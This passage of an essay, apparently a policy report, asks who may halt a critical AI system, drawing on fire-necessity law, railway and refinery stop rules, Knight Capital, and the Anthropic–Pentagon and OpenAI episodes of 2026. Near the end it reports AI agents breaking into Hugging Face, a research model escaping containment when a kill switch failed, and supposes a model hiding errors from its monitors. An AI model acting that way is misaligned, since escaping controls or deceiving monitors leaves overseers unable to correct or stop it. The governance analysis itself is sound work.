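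McKean used the story in a case about flour. In April 1777, with a British army expected in Philadelphia, officials moved private stores of food out of the city to keep them from the enemy, and promised to return everything to its owners. The British captured the depot too, along with 227 barrels of flour belonging to a man named Sparhawk, who claimed a little over £919. His lawyer argued that a state owes its own citizens the same respect for property in war as in peace. The court refused to compensate him, on the principle that it is better for one person to suffer a loss than for the public to. It also said that the official who first heard the claim had no power to award damages.

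During the San Francisco fire of 24 December 1849, John Geary, the alcalde (the city's chief magistrate), blew up the house and store of Pascal Surocco and others while they were still carrying out their goods. The fire passed over the site a few minutes later. The owners claimed $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). The court held that a person who destroys a house in good faith, under apparent necessity, to stop a fire is not liable to its owner. It reasoned that otherwise "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin". The owners could not recover even for the goods they might have saved, because waiting for them to finish could have made the demolition useless.

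Geary had argued that his office gave him the authority. The court relied instead on a right of necessity, which it considered older than government and therefore available to anyone. In the case of the AI system, this right helps the grid engineer most, because the engineer has the least authority of other kinds. But necessity excuses only what the danger requires. It does not oblige the payments operator to obey the engineer, and it gives nobody a right to keep the system off once the danger has passed. Governments also claim necessity, and constitutions limit what they can do on that basis.

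The fire cases are also easier than most AI cases would be. Everybody in San Francisco could see the flames, and Surocco's house would have burned anyway. A grid engineer who sees unexplained commands may have only a small chance of being right, and the services a halt would interrupt may be working perfectly.

### Who pays if the halt was a mistake

The rules on when people must pay for property they destroy in an emergency affect how willing they are to act. A mayor who must always pay for buildings he pulls down to stop a fire has a reason to let it spread. In *American Print Works v Lawrence* (1847), a New Jersey court described a milder rule for private citizens, who could pull down a building but were liable if they had misjudged the necessity. A statute made certain officers' judgement of the necessity conclusive, so they had little to fear from a mistake and less reason to avoid one.

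*Surocco* falls between these rules. The court let the person who acted judge whether the destruction was necessary, based on how things looked at the time. It did not trust the owner's judgement, which it thought "clouded by interest". But the person who acted had to show the necessity clearly in every case, and had to pay for any house torn down without real or apparent necessity.

The difference between real and apparent necessity matters greatly for AI. In the earlier invented example, a chance of disaster just above 3% was enough to justify a $6 billion halt. If the law excuses a halt only when the danger was real, whoever orders one on those odds has about a 97% chance of owing $6 billion. No engineer would take that risk, and few companies could afford to. If the law instead excuses any halt that a competent person would have ordered on the same evidence, the engineer is free to act.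 Even then, a court used to cases about visible fires might not accept a 3% chance of disaster as a necessity.

Other things besides liability keep people from halting a system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI did harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone might have stopped it, they sometimes lacked the legal power and sometimes the technical means. For economic and social harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional.

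### Should the losers be compensated?

Protecting the person who orders a halt leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. In the San Francisco fire the alcalde also blew up a house that might have survived. Its owner sued the city and lost in the California Supreme Court in *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), and the court followed that ruling a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. An opinion in the New York Supreme Court's *Russell v. Mayor of New-York* (1845) had already rejected the argument that such destruction takes private property for public use, which would have required compensation.

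The obvious counterargument is that it is unfair for a port to bear the cost alone when the whole country is safer because it stopped work. Geary's own lawyers said that if anyone owed the owners money, it was the people whose houses had survived. They pointed to a maritime rule called general average, under which everyone with property on board shares the loss when a crew throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship. In the invented example, where the halt costs $6 billion and saves $200 billion, each beneficiary would pay about 3% of what they stood to lose.

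Compensation would also reduce resistance, because a port that expects payment has less reason to lobby against a halt, reconnect in secret or hide signs of a fault. An authority that has to pay will also look harder for a milder measure.

However, the prospect of paying compensation can also make an authority hesitate. If the treasury owes billions after every halt, the finance ministry will have the same reason to hesitate as the Lord Mayor did. Losses are hard to measure, because some of them would have happened anyway. Surocco's house is the extreme case, since the fire would have destroyed it within minutes. A deployer that expects full compensation also has little reason to pay for a fallback.

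Some of these objections are to the amount of compensation rather than to compensation itself. In the earlier example, a halt cost $6 billion without fallbacks and $1.8 billion with them. If a rule covered only the losses a well-prepared deployer would have suffered, it would pay out $1.8 billion, and those who had not prepared would bear the other $4.2 billion. The rule would be harsh on a small haulage company that had no means of preparing, so it would need exceptions.

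General average has a different weakness, because it assumes that the ship was really in danger. A precautionary halt that proves unnecessary saves no property. It does protect everyone against a risk, but people normally pay for that protection in advance, as they do with insurance. A fund that developers and deployers paid into every year would suit these halts better than a levy afterwards. It would also spare the person who decides on a halt from paying for it. The court in *Surocco* hoped that the legislature would settle in advance who could destroy a building and how its owner would be paid.

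### Eight tests

No single account is enough to determine who may halt the system, but together the accounts and the fire cases provide questions to ask about any halt.

| Test | What it asks | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Did a law, contract or procedure give this person or body the power beforehand? | Consent and democracy |
| Competence and evidence | Does the decider understand both the system and the services that rely on it, and is the evidence strong enough for the harm a halt would do? | Raz |
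| Proportionality | Would a milder halt do? | Lazar's measures of power |
| Time limit | When does the halt end unless somebody renews it? | Necessity, which ends with the danger |
| Published reasons | Can outsiders see why the halt happened and on what authority? | Buchanan and Keohane |
| Review | Can somebody independent overturn it? | Buchanan and Keohane; the fire cases |
| A voice for those affected | Can deployers and the public, including people abroad, put their case? | Democracy; Buchanan and Keohane |
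| Compensation | Did a rule settle in advance who bears the loss? | The fire cases |

Buchanan and Keohane hold that a body has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of their criteria it meets, and these tests are best used the same way. An engineer who stops a runaway system with a minute to spare may fail half of the tests and still have acted rightly, but a ministry that had months to prepare cannot plead lack of time. Prior authorisation is currently rare. Of forty AI laws and policy documents that Perez surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a halt or when the system could run again.

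Several of the tests conflict, especially speed and review. No court could hear a case while a cascade like the Iberian one was under way. Review afterwards may come too late to help. The court decided *Surocco* more than three years after the fire. A common compromise is to let one person act at once and make the halt lapse unless an independent body confirms it within, say, three days. But if that body cannot agree, a faulty system restarts automatically. It would be safer for a full shutdown to lapse into a milder halt, in which the system runs slowly and people check its commands while the body continues to deliberate.

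Publishing the reasons for a halt can conflict with security, because explaining how to get round a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. The authority could still publish, on the first day, its legal basis, the kind of danger and the halt's end date, and show the technical evidence to independent reviewers in private. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) describes a similar tension over the standard of evidence, where too low a standard means deployers can never rely on the service and too high a standard leaves a dangerous system running for too long.

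Competence can conflict with independence. The developer has the most evidence and the most to lose from admitting a fault, while an outside reviewer may depend on the developer for every record. A government that wants a competent, independent reviewer has to train its own experts and give them access to the system while it is working normally. It will be too late to start in an emergency, such as when transmission lines are overloaded.

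## May the engineers who run the system stop it on their own judgement?

The people who run an AI system usually notice a fault before anybody with a public mandate does. In the scenario, the grid engineers see the overloaded transmission lines while the minister knows nothing about them. The engineers could cut the grid operator's connection within seconds. Reporting the problem through a manager and a director to the ministry might take an hour, and each person in that chain knows less about transmission lines than the one before.

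But the engineers see only part of what a halt would do. In the earlier invented example, a halt cost $6 billion and was worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above 3%. An engineer who sees only the $1 billion that falls on the grid will put the threshold at 0.5%, and may halt the system far too readily. She also has no mandate from the workers who would go unpaid, and they can't remove her or make her explain herself. And if forty engineers may each stop the system alone, the most nervous of them decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

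### Trains, refineries and reactors

Railways have long let many kinds of staff give a danger signal. On London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all had to carry detonators, small charges clipped to the rail that exploded under a passing wheel. Perez found in the company's rule book that a driver who heard one had no discretion and had to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as another sign of danger. The railway could probably give this right to so many people because a detonator stopped only the trains that reached it and the people who carried detonators knew the line.

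Passengers have a weaker right. On current British trains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. One operator counted 219 malicious uses of the alarm in 2018, which is a good reason not to let every passenger stop a train in a tunnel. But this arrangement depends on somebody answering. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Staff who may report a danger but not stop the system also need to know at once that somebody has heard them.

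Refineries separate recommending a shutdown from ordering one. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, a rule adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, allows any employee to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. The California Legislature's analysis of a bill, SB 966, describes the same division and includes contractors' employees among those who may recommend a shutdown. Trained operators make the decision partly because stopping a refinery abruptly can itself release hazardous material.

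Trained staff can still misjudge a danger. In 2014, control-room staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, received several high-pressure alarms and blamed them on a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Nuclear reactor operators have more freedom to stop than refinery workers do. A 1976 American industry standard, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed, authorizes operators to shut down a reactor if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. Restarting it is harder, because someone must first work out why it stopped and establish that it can run safely. Operators can have this freedom partly because grids keep spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of a power station. If one AI system balanced the whole grid, there might be no comparable backup for it.

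Most American workers have only the right to refuse dangerous work. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory refused a foreman's order to work on a mesh screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a regulation that forbids employers to discriminate against workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. The regulation does not let those workers order the employer to remove the hazard, let alone close the plant.

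A right to refuse becomes less useful as work becomes automated. If every grid command needs an engineer's approval, engineers can stop the system by withholding it. If the system sends its own commands, it will keep running even after they all walk out. The Whirlpool regulation would not help them in either case, since they are in no personal danger in the control room.

### The landing order and the runaway trading program

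11 September 2001 was Ben Sliney's first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command center. Hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and another at 9:03. Controllers in Boston and New York stopped departures in their areas within minutes, and Sliney later extended the ban to the whole country. At 9:42 the command center learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and he ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission, in its final report as quoted by 911plus, called the order unprecedented and wrote that about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident.

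Sliney gave the landing order without first asking headquarters, though the supervisors and specialists around him had advised him on it. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), he testified that he believed he had the authority because his job was to keep the national airspace safe and efficient. Monte Belger, who had been the FAA's acting deputy administrator, agreed. He pointed out that the command center stopped flights every day, though not on that scale.

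Going up the chain of command could have taken a long time that morning. At about 8:55 a manager in New York tried to report the second hijacking to the regional managers, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably the first, and refused to be disturbed.

Doubt about who has authority can waste time even when superiors answer. Sliney told the 9/11 Commission that an unidentified aircraft had approached New York at 300 knots a few weeks before the hearing. The air defence command asked whether he was requesting fighters, and he did not know whether he was allowed to request them. Officials took several minutes to confirm that he was, and by then the aircraft had passed Manhattan. It turned out to be on a photography flight.

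On 1 August 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital could stop a faulty system but had no instructions about when to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who had installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the program once an order was filled, so the program now kept trading. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

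From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system went on trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set the old program running on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

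Disconnecting the faulty router would have done little harm to anyone outside Knight, because it normally handled about 1% of trading in American shares and customers could have used other brokers. Knight's staff looked for the cause first, as engineers naturally do, while the firm lost more each minute than most of them would earn in a lifetime. Sliney, by contrast, stopped the traffic without knowing how many aircraft had been hijacked.

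These cases are good evidence that clear authority saves time, but not that people on the spot usually judge well. Sliney is famous partly because he was right. He also had an unusually good way to stop air traffic, since pilots and controllers land aircraft every day. An engineer who disconnects an AI system from a national grid may be asking colleagues to do something they have never practised.

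### The unused button

Steven McCluskey died after riders left him caught in an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. He fell shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat as the steps caught his clothing. Two riders pulled at him briefly, but for more than twenty minutes nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The transit authority then reminded the public that anyone may press the red button in an emergency, as The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports.

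The riders may not have noticed the button, or each may have assumed that somebody else was dealing with the emergency. In July the same escalator trapped a second rider, who escaped with a hand injury. This time somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that it was the person just ahead of the rider. The transit authority had run a safety campaign between the two accidents, but people may have learned just as much from news of the death.

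Professionals often fail to use a stop as well. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast, but Flight Safety Foundation research cited by Perez found that they do so in only about 3% of such cases. Engineers who run an AI system have a further reason to hesitate. Everybody will know which engineer wrongly stopped the country's payments, whereas one who lets a fault run shares the blame with colleagues who did the same. An employer that wants its staff to use a stop button has to let them practise with it and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

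### What AI staff may do

AI companies have published more about stopping a release or a training run than about stopping a model that customers already use. Fortune (2025) reported that a four-person panel at OpenAI, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a new system it finds unsafe. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule under which monitoring tools are meant to alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

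This rule would have helped at Knight, because it makes stopping the default when nobody can explain what is happening. It also means an engineer doesn't have to be braver than her colleagues to stop the system. But pausing a training run mainly affects the developer, while pausing a deployed model on every unexplained alarm could repeatedly cut off banks and ports. Perez compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. A developer may have private instructions for its engineers, but its customers cannot plan around instructions they have never seen.

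Whistleblower law does little to fill this gap, because it protects people who report a danger rather than people who stop it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. A developer's engineer may therefore be safe from dismissal if she reports a dangerous model to the state's attorney general, but may not be if she switches it off. She could also be sued for switching it off, or even prosecuted if she was not authorised to use the controls. The grid engineer works for a deployer, so this law does not protect her even if she only makes a report.

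### Justified or only excused

In the 1950s, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between justifying an act and excusing it. People who justify an act accept responsibility for it and argue that it was right, while those who excuse it admit that it was wrong but argue that they were not fully to blame.

Suppose a grid engineer disconnects the system without permission because a line seems about to fail and her manager does not answer the phone. The halt was justified if a competent engineer would have read the evidence the same way and nothing milder would have worked, even if an inspection later shows that the line would have held. Suppose instead that she disconnects the system because she misreads a frozen display after eleven hours on shift. That halt was a mistake, but her exhaustion may excuse it. Her colleagues should support the first halt and do the same next time. They should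 reverse the second as soon as it is safe, and the grid operator should shorten its shifts.

A halt without permission is harder to justify if the engineer had a quick way to ask. If she had ten minutes to spare and the duty manager answers within two minutes, she should have called first.

Her choice is harder if the manager answers and refuses. The manager may know that a hospital's generators are broken, or may only be worried about the company's revenue. If there is time, she should report the danger to somebody outside the manager's control. If there isn't, she can judge by whether the manager has told her anything that changes her view of the danger. If people are likely to die within minutes and the manager's only objection is that a halt would be expensive, she has a strong case for stopping the system anyway. Her justification would end when the danger did, like the right of necessity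 in the fire cases.

### How far an engineer's decision should reach

An engineer has a much better claim to stop one part of a system for half an hour than to end a national service. It makes more sense to judge a stoppage by which services would fail, and whether they could recover before reserves ran out, than by how many connections she cuts. In the scenario, the grid operator has a single connection to the AI system, but cutting it would affect the whole country. Engineers might be justified in holding the system's grid commands for thirty minutes while they check them, but may not be justified in disconnecting the system altogether if too few people remain who could balance the grid by hand.

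For anything larger, the refinery rule is a useful model. The engineer recommends a halt, and a trained person on duty, who can see the effects on payments and freight as well as on the grid, has a few minutes to order or refuse it. The two should agree beforehand what happens if no answer comes. The Metropolitan Railway's drivers had to treat silence as danger, and an engineer who gets no reply could similarly be allowed to slow the system, but not to shut it off for everyone.

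An engineer's knowledge of transmission lines does not qualify her to decide that a country should go without electronic payments for a month. A halt that long leaves time for people with a wider view and a public mandate to take over the decision, and they will need her to tell them what she saw.

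## May the company that owns the system switch it off?

In the scenario, the developer can stop the country's payments, freight and grid control without asking anyone. Ordinary law usually also gives it the right to do so, because a company may decide what to do with its own property and owes its customers only what it has promised them. Contracts for cloud and AI services commonly let the supplier suspend an account at once over a security threat, a breach of its rules or an unpaid bill, and often let it end the service for any reason after giving notice.

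If the developer breaks its contract, the payments operator can claim damages, but the contract probably caps them far below the real loss. A court is also unlikely to order the developer to keep the system running. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order the supermarket chain Safeway to reopen a loss-making shop that its lease required it to keep open. The judges thought courts were badly placed to supervise the running of a business, and that obeying the order might cost the company far more than the landlord had lost. A worker whose wages fail to arrive because of the shutdown could not sue the developer at all.

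### Businesses that may not simply stop

Unlike most trades, innkeepers, ferrymen and common carriers (businesses that offer to transport goods or people for anyone) long had a duty under English law to serve every customer who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse. In *Lane v Cotton* (1701), Chief Justice Holt gave the example of a blacksmith who refuses to shoe a traveller's horse, and said that the traveller could sue. The smith had invited the public to rely on him, and a traveller with a lame horse could not easily go elsewhere.

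The US Supreme Court extended this reasoning to Chicago's grain warehouses in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). It upheld a state limit on their prices because owners who devote their property to a public use must accept some public control. But the court added that an owner could escape this control by ending that use, so the duty governed how a company served the public but did not stop it from closing.

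Section 214 of the US Communications Act took away much of telephone and telegraph companies' freedom to shut off service. Under a rule Congress added in 1943, a carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that doing so will not harm the public. The carrier notifies its customers, who can object. The FCC then weighs the cost of continuing against the need for the service, and considers whether adequate alternatives exist and what they would cost. Many applications have taken effect automatically after a month or two because the FCC did not intervene. The FCC can also authorise a temporary or emergency interruption.

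Even a carrier's duty to keep operating has limits. In *Brooks-Scanlon Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana could not force a company to keep running a railway at a loss.

Section 214 does not bind AI developers, because it covers only telecommunications carriers. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that even broadband internet access falls outside that category. European law goes somewhat further for finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts for critical computing services to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. That would help the payments operator leave a supplier in an orderly way, but the requirement was not written for a supplier that believes its own product is dangerous.

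### Should an AI provider have a duty to serve?

The case for requiring the developer to give a year's notice before withdrawing the system starts from how customers came to depend on it. The developer sold the system as a replacement for clerks and grid staff, and its customers let those people go. When the contract comes up for renewal, the developer could demand ten times the price, and the payments operator would have to pay. The developer would profit from the threat of a halt without ordering one. Competition limits this power only if customers can switch quickly. Giving a year's notice would burden the developer little compared with the harm a sudden withdrawal would do to the country.

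However, the same duty could force a developer to run a system it believes is unsafe. Suppose the developer's engineers find that the model has begun to hide its errors from the programs that monitor it. Under a rule like section 214, the developer would have to file an application, notify its customers and wait, while the model went on balancing the grid. If the lines then failed, people would blame the developer for a system it had asked to stop. A developer under such a rule may also prefer not to look closely for faults, since each one it found would start a public procedure.

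The words "reduce, or impair" would also cause problems. It is easy to tell whether a phone line carries calls, but harder to tell whether a change to a model impairs the service, and developers change their models constantly. A new safety filter that blocks some grid commands arguably impairs it, and so does replacing an old model with a better one that behaves differently. If every such change needed approval, the developer might leave a known weakness in place for months. Deployers would also have less reason to pay for a fallback if the law guaranteed them the original system.

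Electricity companies in California already have both a duty to supply power and a right to shut it off. In 2012 the state's utilities commission confirmed that San Diego Gas & Electric could cut power without prior approval when high winds threatened to bring down its lines and start fires. The commission reviews afterwards whether a shutoff was reasonable.

The law could treat AI developers similarly. A developer would need to give notice and get approval before stopping a system for commercial reasons, but could halt it at once for safety and would have to show a regulator within days what it had seen. Commercial and safety reasons are hard to tell apart, because a developer that wants higher prices can find a safety concern in almost any model. A reviewer could check whether the developer also stopped the model for its most profitable customers, and whether the concern disappeared once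 the complaining customer agreed to pay.

### Starlink, the prosecutor's email and the refinery

Private companies have already cut off or limited important users, though so far the best-known cases involve satellites and office software rather than AI.

SpaceX's Starlink satellites gave Ukraine's army internet access after the Russian invasion of February 2022. In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian naval drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there. He said he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to extend coverage to Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, explaining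 that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage already reached Crimea. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Musk's decision had left the fleet free to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

By Musk's account, he refused to extend a service and did not halt one. The difference matters in contract law, but the drones stopped either way. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered an actual shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called that report inaccurate. Whichever account is right, one businessman was making decisions that affected the course of a war, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters had asked him to make them.

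In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected, and said the company had stayed in touch with the court during the process that led to this. The Associated Press report and Smith's statement can both be true, because Khan lost his email while the court as a whole kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

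Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries and more than 6,000 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it, and the European Union put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025. A few days later, Microsoft cut off its employees' email and messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It argued that Microsoft had given no notice and had withheld Nayara's own data, that Nayara had paid for its licences, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service before the hearing on 30 July and said it was talking to the EU about keeping it running. Nayara dropped its case, so no judge decided whether the suspension had been lawful.

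Nayara could still refine oil without email. If the same supplier had also provided an AI system that controlled the refinery, a week would have been a long time to wait for a hearing. Both Microsoft cases began with sanctions, and a company that faces heavy penalties for doing too little has a reason to cut off more than the law requires.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon went further and acted against a supplier that had not cut it off. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 27 February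 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, so that the service would not end at once. Three days earlier, he had threatened to treat the company either as a security risk or as a supplier with a duty to serve. Under the second threat, he would have used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

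The government's main argument concerned Anthropic's power to halt Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

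Anthropic replied that it had no such power. The Pentagon and its contractors ran their own copies of Claude, and Anthropic could not access, change or shut down those copies, or see what they were asked to do. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government offered no evidence against this, and its lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

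Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute Hegseth had used targets covert sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning any. Many other suppliers could also slip something harmful into an update. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

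A second case, under a broader 2018 statute, had the opposite outcome. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the statute did not require a bad motive. Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber".

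Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading will make it riskier for technology companies to work with the military at all.

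On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

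The appeals court's point about new versions applies well beyond the military. If a grid operator runs its own copy of a model, the developer cannot suddenly halt it, but the operator still needs the developer to repair faults and keep up with new kinds of attack. A developer that withholds updates can end a service slowly without switching anything off. Running a private copy also creates a safety risk, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can only warn its customers and hope that they stop using the model.

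### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some of its own work twice in 2026. Both halts concerned training and evaluation, so neither took away a service the public relied on.

The first followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It reported great cost and delay. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI promised not to bill customers for this.

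On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September it proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

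OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That would have been fast enough to prevent most of Knight Capital's losses, if somebody had given the order. But under OpenAI's August rules, the order might come as much as an hour after the company's monitoring detects the problem.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. They are weaker evidence of what it would do with a system that banks and ports depend on, because pausing a training run mainly affects the developer. OpenAI also kept selling during this period. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so high that it stopped accepting new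 subscribers to its $200 plan.

### Why a company may halt too late

A company compares its own costs and losses, which may be very different from the country's. In the earlier invented example, a $6 billion halt was worthwhile for the country if the chance of a $200 billion disaster was above 3%. Suppose the halt would cost the developer $1 billion in lost sales, and a disaster would cost it $10 billion, because it would go bankrupt before paying any more. Halting would then be in the developer's interest only if the chance of disaster was above 10%. At 5% it would keep the system running, although the country would expect to lose $10 billion by running it and $6 billion by stopping.

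The same arithmetic can make a company halt too readily. If the service barely makes money and stopping it would cost the developer only $50 million, the developer would halt it whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 0.5%. At a 1% chance, it would switch off the system, and the country would pay $6 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion. A company is therefore more likely to stop a system too late if the system is very profitable, as systems that a whole society depends on probably will be.

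Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that stops alone risks losing customers to one that does not. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. A joint pause would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone, but each company would still gain by leaving it early.

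Internal rules can help only if the people who profit from the system cannot overrule them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed.

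Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has kept a system running to protect its revenue. Before the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models in June 2026, officials had asked the company to fix a weakness in one of them or withdraw that model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic refused and put its consumer product before safety. Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious, and a refusal alone would not show whether the company was protecting its revenue or resisting an unfounded demand.

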